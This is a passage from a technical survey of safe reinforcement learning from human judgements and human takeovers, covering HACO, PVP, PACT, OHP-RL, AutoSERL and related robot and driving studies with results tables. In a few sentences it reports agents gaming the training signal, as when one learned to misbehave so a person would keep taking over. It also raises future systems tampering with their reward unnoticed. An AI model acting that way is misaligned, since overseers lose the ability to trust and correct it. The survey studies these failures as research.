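| Method | What happens live during training | Who gave the judgements in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST in 3D | People explore, and the agent does not act | Contractors |
| DROPJ | People drive, and the agent does not act | Two labellers |
| PreSa | Nothing, once recordings exist | A program, and people for two driving tasks |
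| RLSF | The agent explores without protection | A program |
| Parenting | The agent acts, but asks first in unfamiliar places | A program |

### Where the recordings come from

The first three methods need someone or something to produce recordings. Contractors could share the work in the apple arena because anyone can walk around it. Rahtz and colleagues give helicopter flight as an example of a task that only a few experts could explore safely. Aerobatics would be harder still, since the experts would have to record the manoeuvres themselves.

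The recordings in the other two studies were less safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues report no unsafe states during training, but this covers only the agent's behaviour. They made the 600 recordings for the basic racing game themselves and sometimes drove unsafely on purpose, to stand in for past failures. For PreSa's driving tasks, the researchers recorded partly trained policies, which had learned by trial and error in a simulator. In one of PreSa's other tasks, up to 80 per cent of the clips were unsafe. Recordings of unsafe behaviour may already exist for machines that have been in use for years, but for a new machine someone would have to cause accidents to get them.

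It is unclear whether training a world model requires unsafe recordings. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including some, if necessary in a harmless form, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall or a touched block, then trained new world models and collected new sketches. The resulting agents were about as safe as before. This test is better evidence than the recommendation, but it used tasks where a recording can show the danger approaching.

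### Dangers that give no warning

A contractor can walk up to a cliff edge and stop, so the approach can be recorded safely and a rater can mark it down. Some dangers have no such approach to record. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which is safe until the robot opens its gripper and the cup falls and breaks.

They suggest recording the same task with plastic cups and hoping that what the world model learns will also apply to porcelain. The agent might also avoid accidents by staying close to behaviour that people rated highly, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. This would not have been enough in the arena where the red blocks stood between the agent and the apples.

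### Dangers that people miss

The rater also has to recognise danger. DROPJ still worked when the rater made many mistakes about which of two safe clips was better, even when the researchers changed 60 per cent of those answers. Mistakes about safety were far more harmful, and although the car drove fairly well with up to 10 per cent of them, it failed once the share passed 15 per cent. Reasonable differences of opinion also had an effect, as the second labeller usually accepted driving close to the grass and the car trained on those labels drove near the edge slightly more often.

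Rahtz and colleagues expect this assumption to become less reliable as AI systems grow more capable. People can see a robot touching a red block, but a future system might tamper with its reward in ways no rater would notice. Simulating the behaviour first would not help, because the simulated version would look harmless too.

### Errors in the world model

Recordings of safe behaviour contain the least information about dangerous places, so a world model trained on them is likely to be least accurate where accidents happen. In the apple arena, apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. If the blocks were not visible at the start of a run, the world model put them in arbitrary places. The researchers avoided this by starting every run where the agent could see the blocks, but the delivery robot may not be able to see the staircase when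 it sets off.

These errors also affect the judgements. The contractors were told to score a clip 0 if it was too blurred to make out and −1 if it showed danger. The reward model can therefore learn to score an unsafe place as neutral if the world model draws it badly. DROPJ lets labellers skip such clips, but the reward model then gets no information about them. Both labellers skipped 172 of 600 pairs, partly because the images contained things that made no sense.

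A crude world model can still be useful. The DROPJ car drove fairly well with a world model that was trained on only 25 recordings and could barely render a bend, but it failed with one trained on ten. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both made the driving much worse. The reward model had probably learned to give grey a higher reward than green, the kind of causal confusion Tien and colleagues found in their robots.

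Ideally, developers would test the finished agent inside the world model before deploying it. Rahtz and colleagues say their world model was not accurate enough for this, so they chose the reward model's settings by trying agents in the actual arena. With a real robot, those trials would have been live exploration. Newer world models learn from far more footage. Kazantzidis and colleagues cite V-JEPA 2, which trained on more than a million hours of video before learning from robot data. That should help with ordinary scenes, but recordings of a building still do not show what a fall down its stairs looks like if nobody has fallen there.

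## Letting the human take over

A person beside the robot can stop it before it falls down the stairs, so no recording of a fall is needed. When she sees it turn towards the staircase, she takes the controls and steers it back into the corridor. The program stores both the move the robot was about to make and the move she made instead, so the robot can learn from the mistake without falling.

In the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the overseers also stopped bad moves before they took effect. In a takeover, the person keeps driving until the danger has passed, so the agent also gets a demonstration of how to escape it.

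### Two drivers in one car

Li and colleagues built Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) around such takeovers. At every step the agent proposes an action, and the supervisor at the wheel either lets it through or presses a paddle and drives the simulated car herself. The car's behaviour is therefore a mixture of two policies:

π_mixed(a|s) = π_agent(a|s) · (1 − I(s, a)) + π_human(a|s) · G(s)

I(s, a) is 1 if the person rejects action a and 0 if she accepts it. G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes an action she rejects. Suppose the delivery robot at position 3 proposes going right 50 per cent of the time, left 30 per cent and onto the stairs 20 per cent. If the person rejects only the stairs and always sends the robot right instead, it goes right 70 per cent of the time and left 30 per cent.

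The car gets no reward for driving. Instead it learns a proxy value Q, which the program adjusts after each takeover to reduce

Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, human's action)

This ranks the person's action above the one she rejected, so every takeover in effect compares two actions in the same state, and she does not have to answer a separate question. The program also passes these values back to earlier steps and gives the agent a bonus for varied actions so that it explores whatever the person permits.

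The proxy value alone doesn't teach the car to drive without help, because it describes how well the car and the person do together. HACO therefore adds a cost for causing a takeover:

C = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the human's action)

An action combines steering with acceleration or braking, so it can be drawn as an arrow. The cost is 0 if the policy's arrow and the human's point the same way, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. It applies only at the first step of a takeover, and the policy learns to avoid actions that lead to high costs later.

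Li and colleagues tested how the penalty for takeovers affects training. Without it, the car drove straight at the edge of the road, where the person had always rescued it. With a flat penalty of 1 per takeover, the trained car never moved from its starting point. People react late, so the car may already be braking correctly when the person takes over, and a flat penalty then punishes it for braking. Neither version completed a test drive, though each had only one training run.

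### Crashes and human effort in the simulator

The main experiment used 50 simulated road scenes with traffic, cones and other obstacles for training, and 50 new ones for testing. One person supervised each training run. The comparison included standard reinforcement learning (SAC and PPO) with a written reward that penalised crashes. It also included HG-DAgger and IWR, which let a person take over too but only imitate that person's driving. IWR gives extra weight to what the person does during takeovers.

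| Method | Training steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% |
| SAC with a limit on crashes | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% |
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 | 69% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.8 | 4% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 1.5 | 64% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |

HACO produced a driver about as good as SAC's, with about one ninetieth of the crashes during training. The person drove for about 8,300 of the 30,000 steps, and training took 50 minutes. A policy that imitated 36,000 steps of recorded human driving succeeded on only 1 per cent of the test roads.

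The crash rate per step fell much less than the total number of crashes, to a little over a third of SAC's, so most of the reduction came from shorter training. The lower total still matters to anyone who has to pay for the crashes, but the person did not prevent all of them. The trained car was also no safer than SAC's, with 0.79 crashes per test drive against 0.73. A human driver had 0.16.

The success rate dropped to 40 per cent when the person supervising took over less often and drove for longer each time.

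### Proxy Value Propagation

HACO widens the gap between the two actions' values without limit, so the values can grow very large. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which Peng and colleagues first published in 2023, fixes them instead. After a takeover, the program trains the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1:

loss = (Q(s, human's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent's action) + 1)²

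Most steps involve no takeover and have no label. For these, PVP uses temporal-difference learning, which moves the value of an action towards the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows:

Q(s, a) → γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Suppose the person stops the delivery robot at the stairs and sends it right. At position 3, "right" is then worth 1 and "stairs" −1. With γ = 0.9, a step right is worth 0.9 from position 2 and 0.81 from position 1. A step left from position 2 is worth only 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The robot therefore learns to go right from position 2, although nobody corrected it there. When Peng and colleagues switched off this propagation of values, the success rate on new roads fell from 86 to 22 per cent.

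PVP also draws half of each training batch from takeovers and half from the agent's own driving. Takeovers become rare as the agent improves, and when both kinds of data were kept in one pool, the car sometimes lost the ability to pull away at the start, even after several demonstrations.

### Why rewarding takeovers backfires

Using +1 and −1 as rewards is difficult because a program can only learn from a reward if it knows which state came next. The rejected action was never carried out, so its next state is unknown. Trying the action to find out would cause the accident that the person had just prevented.

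That leaves only the +1 for the person's actions. A robot that keeps heading for the stairs then earns 1 for each step the person has to drive, while a robot that drives well by itself earns nothing. In a preliminary experiment by Peng and colleagues, the agent learned to misbehave so that the person would stay in control, and it never learned the task, however much the person helped.

PVP avoids this by setting the values directly, which requires no next state. States where the person took over still get high values, but only for her action, so the robot can get those values by copying her, not by provoking a takeover.

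### PVP's results and the user study

Peng and colleagues repeated the driving experiment with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel. PVP reached 86 per cent success after 40,000 steps, and the person drove for 37 per cent of them. In CARLA, another driving simulator, it reached 73 per cent after 24,000 steps, compared with 60 for IWR, 47 for HG-DAgger and 40 for HACO. Standard methods had no success there even after a million steps.

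HACO reached 83 per cent with a steering wheel in 2022 but only 14 per cent in the keyboard experiment. The keyboard figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to the control device, the person or chance. This makes comparisons between takeover methods uncertain.

Training with PVP caused about 77 crashes. A person who drove alone with the keyboard crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 1.3 times per thousand, so takeovers could hardly have brought the rate close to zero. Peng and colleagues prove a limit that makes this dependence explicit:

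expected unwanted actions ≤ (κ + ε · ψ) / (1 − γ)

On the left side, the discount factor γ gives later actions less weight. κ is the probability that, at a given step, the agent does something unwanted and the person fails to step in. ε is an upper limit on how often the person's own actions are bad, and ψ is the share of steps she controls. As the agent improves, ψ shrinks, but κ still depends on her attention.

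Five students with driving licences and video-game experience also rated four methods on a scale of 1 to 5. A high stress score means the trainer felt relaxed.

| Method | Followed the trainer's intentions | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

HACO probably got its low stress score because it picks actions partly at random, which makes its driving jittery. PVP always takes the action it rates highest, so the car is easier to predict. When Peng and colleagues made PVP choose partly at random too, its success rate in CARLA dropped to 20 per cent and the person had to drive nearly twice as much. Five people are too few to tell whether PVP and IWR differ on stress, but the complaint about jitter is plausible and easy to act on.

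### From simulated cars to real robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, added an imitation term to PVP and trained a real delivery robot in a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. The robot's only inputs were camera and depth images. It needed 2,000 steps, about seven minutes of supervision, and the whole session took less than 15 minutes.

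Afterwards, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials of driving down an empty corridor and all 20 of stopping for a person who suddenly appeared. It passed static obstacles 85 per cent of the time and walking people 90 per cent. A robot that only imitated a similar amount of human driving succeeded between 25 and 60 per cent of the time on the four tests. Takeovers can therefore teach a real robot quickly, but this one still needs a supervisor because it sometimes fails around walking people.

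Most other work on real robots uses arms, and the usual comparison is with HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues published in 2025. An operator watches the arm and corrects it with a 3D mouse. Unlike in HACO and PVP, the robot also gets a reward when it completes the task. The program keeps the robot's own experience in one store and earlier demonstrations in another. It adds the operator's corrections to both stores and draws on both for each training batch.

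In one later comparison, HIL-SERL had an average success rate of 58 per cent, and the operator controlled 47 per cent of the steps. In another, on different tasks, the average was 84 per cent, and the operator controlled 54 per cent of the steps. In each case, the team running the comparison was testing its own newer method against HIL-SERL as the baseline.

### Joining takeovers with preferences

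HIL-SERL can credit a mistake for a later success. Suppose the delivery robot rolls away from the desk, the operator turns it round, and it then delivers the parcel. The reward at the end raises the value of every earlier step, including the detour.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to correct this with a method called PACT.

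1. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. If estimated progress drops before a takeover, the program marks that stretch as a probable mistake.
3. At the takeover, it compares the values of the robot's action and the operator's. If the robot's action has the higher value, the ranking contradicts the operator's choice, and the size of the gap becomes the correction.
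4. It subtracts the correction from the values it is training towards in the marked stretch, with the largest deduction at the end.
5. It also trains the policy directly to move towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one.

If the robot's action is valued at 0.7 and the operator's at 0.5, the correction is 0.2. The last step of the marked stretch loses the full 0.2, and the first loses only 0.01.

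The team tested PACT against HIL-SERL on a real arm. The intervention rate is the share of steps that the operator controlled.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Intervention rate, HIL-SERL | Intervention rate, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press down a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
| Insert a block into a slot | 73% | 90% | 45.3% | 32.5% |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
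| Put a toy aubergine on a plate | 55% | 70% | 54.9% | 36.6% |
| Move a part between two pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% |
| Average | 58% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |

PACT did better on every task, and average training time fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes, but its correction is crude. HIL-SERL's value estimates for the marked stretches were too high on all five tasks, while PACT's were too low and, on four of the five, further from the actual returns. The gains may therefore come from undervaluing mistakes rather than from valuing them accurately.

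Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, also treat each takeover as a preference for the operator's action, but they vary how strongly it affects the policy. A learned "gate" between 0 and 1 sets the strength in each state, and the program trains it towards

gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(s, operator's action) − Q(s, robot's current action)]))

If the operator's action is worth 2 more than the robot's, the target is 0.88. The target falls to 0.5 when the two actions are equally good, and falls further if the robot's is better. In states the robot reaches without help, training pushes the gate towards zero.

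On a real robot arm, OHP-RL rang a bell in 100 per cent of tests, pushed a ball to its target in 70 per cent and moved a sandbag in 68 per cent. HIL-SERL succeeded in 98, 36 and 16 per cent. Mo and colleagues report that the operator also had to intervene less as training went on. HACO, which ignores the task reward, never rang the bell and succeeded in at most 6 per cent of tests on the other two tasks. This suggests that takeovers cannot always fully replace a reward, especially when success depends on a precise movement.

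### Late takeovers

All these methods assume that the person steps in soon after the mistake. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) examine what happens when the person steps in late. If a robot drifts off its path and the person takes over just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid a tree at the last moment but not to stay on the path.

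In tests on a simulated humanoid, with a program as the expert, long delays led to about three times as many early terminations as short ones for the same amount of expert data.

People who supervised simulated cars also delayed without prompting. Some failed to react in time, and others waited to see whether the car would correct itself. Sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues expect people to wait longer as the agent improves and they come to trust it, so supervisors may be least alert when mistakes are rare.

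Their remedy reintroduces ratings. After a takeover, the person grades how late it was on a four-point scale, from a minor slip to a crash she could no longer prevent. If she was at least as tolerant during a stretch of driving that led to a takeover as during one that did not, the program infers that the stretch with the takeover was worse. It then learns a cost function from these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula.

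On a simulated motorway, 34 per cent of the new method's drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger and 83 per cent for learning from a similar number of ordinary clip comparisons. But the new method also used extra runs with nobody supervising, in which the car was free to crash. Without those runs, its figure was 50 per cent. Its advantage over HG-DAgger was also much smaller at a junction, where the figures were 40 and 45 per cent.

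### What a supervisor cannot teach

Supervision is tiring even when it goes well. Li and colleagues limited sessions to about an hour and had participants rest for at least three hours afterwards. A supervisor has to watch a moving car continuously, because looking away leaves it unprotected, whereas a rater can stop in the middle of a batch of clips.

The agent also picks up the supervisor's caution. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, so HACO's cars drove slowly and often gave way unnecessarily at junctions. A supervisor has little reason to take over from a car that is merely slow, but a rater could give it a low score for being too timid.

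The greatest limitation is that the person has to be able to do the task. Peng and colleagues say that PVP does not work where people cannot demonstrate, and Zhu and colleagues used a program in place of a person for the humanoid because it was too hard for people to control. People could say which of two backflip attempts by the one-legged hopper looked better, even though nobody could have taken over halfway through one.

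A person who can't do a task may still be able to move the robot out of danger. In a test with the sandbag, Mo and colleagues had the operator move the arm to a safe area instead of back onto a good path. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68 to 52 per cent, while the rate for SiLRI, which imitates the operator more closely, fell from 66 to 30. The robot therefore still learned something from rough rescues, although it also had the task reward to learn from.

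### Automating the intervention

Some researchers conclude that a person should not have to do this job. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that operators tire, react at inconsistent speeds and cost money for every hour of training. Their system, AutoSERL, replaces the operator with rules based on a single demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the program guides it back, unless that would mean moving it backwards. If the arm gets stuck near its target, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In tests without random changes to the set-up, the rules switch off once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions.

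The robot succeeded in all 50 test runs on tasks such as plugging in a USB connector and hanging up a spoon. On five of six tasks, it reached 100 per cent success in no more training time than HIL-SERL needed.

AutoSERL did less well when another team tried it on different tasks. In the experiments for *UniIntervene++*, it averaged 74 per cent success, and people still had to control 14 per cent of the steps. In one run, the gripper closed without picking up a ring, and AutoSERL guided the empty gripper along the rest of the path.

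UniIntervene++ chooses among three controllers: the robot's own policy, a program that steers back towards a demonstration, and a scripted plan for the task. It learns from results which one to use, and regularly runs the robot's policy without help to measure the policy's improvement. Across five real tasks, including inserting a tube and folding a towel, it averaged 90 per cent success, compared with 84 per cent for HIL-SERL. Human control fell from 54 per cent of steps to 0.77 per cent.

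Automatic or human interventions still covered 56 per cent of training steps. Much of this help came from the scripted plan, and success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers removed it. Somebody therefore has to know the task well enough to write a plan, which moves the human work to an earlier stage.

Automation also leaves the hardest part of the safety problem to a person. The remaining takeovers happened mainly early in training, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states and need an external override. A person who controls only 0.77 per cent of the steps may still have to watch the rest, and it is hard to stay alert while doing so. AutoSERL's path avoids obstacles that were present during the demonstration, but it offers no such protection if someone later walks into the way.

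### Where the safety figures come from

All the crash counts above come from simulators. The experiments with PACT, OHP-RL, UniIntervene++ and the delivery robot measured results such as success, training time and human effort, but did not report the number of accidents during training. They show that takeovers work on real machines but leave unclear how much damage takeovers prevent. In most of the tasks, a slow arm handled small objects on a table, which gives an operator more time to react than in traffic.

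Li and colleagues chose a simulator because physical experiments could endanger the participants. Their method has therefore still not been tested in the situation that motivated it, a real car learning in traffic with its supervisor on board.
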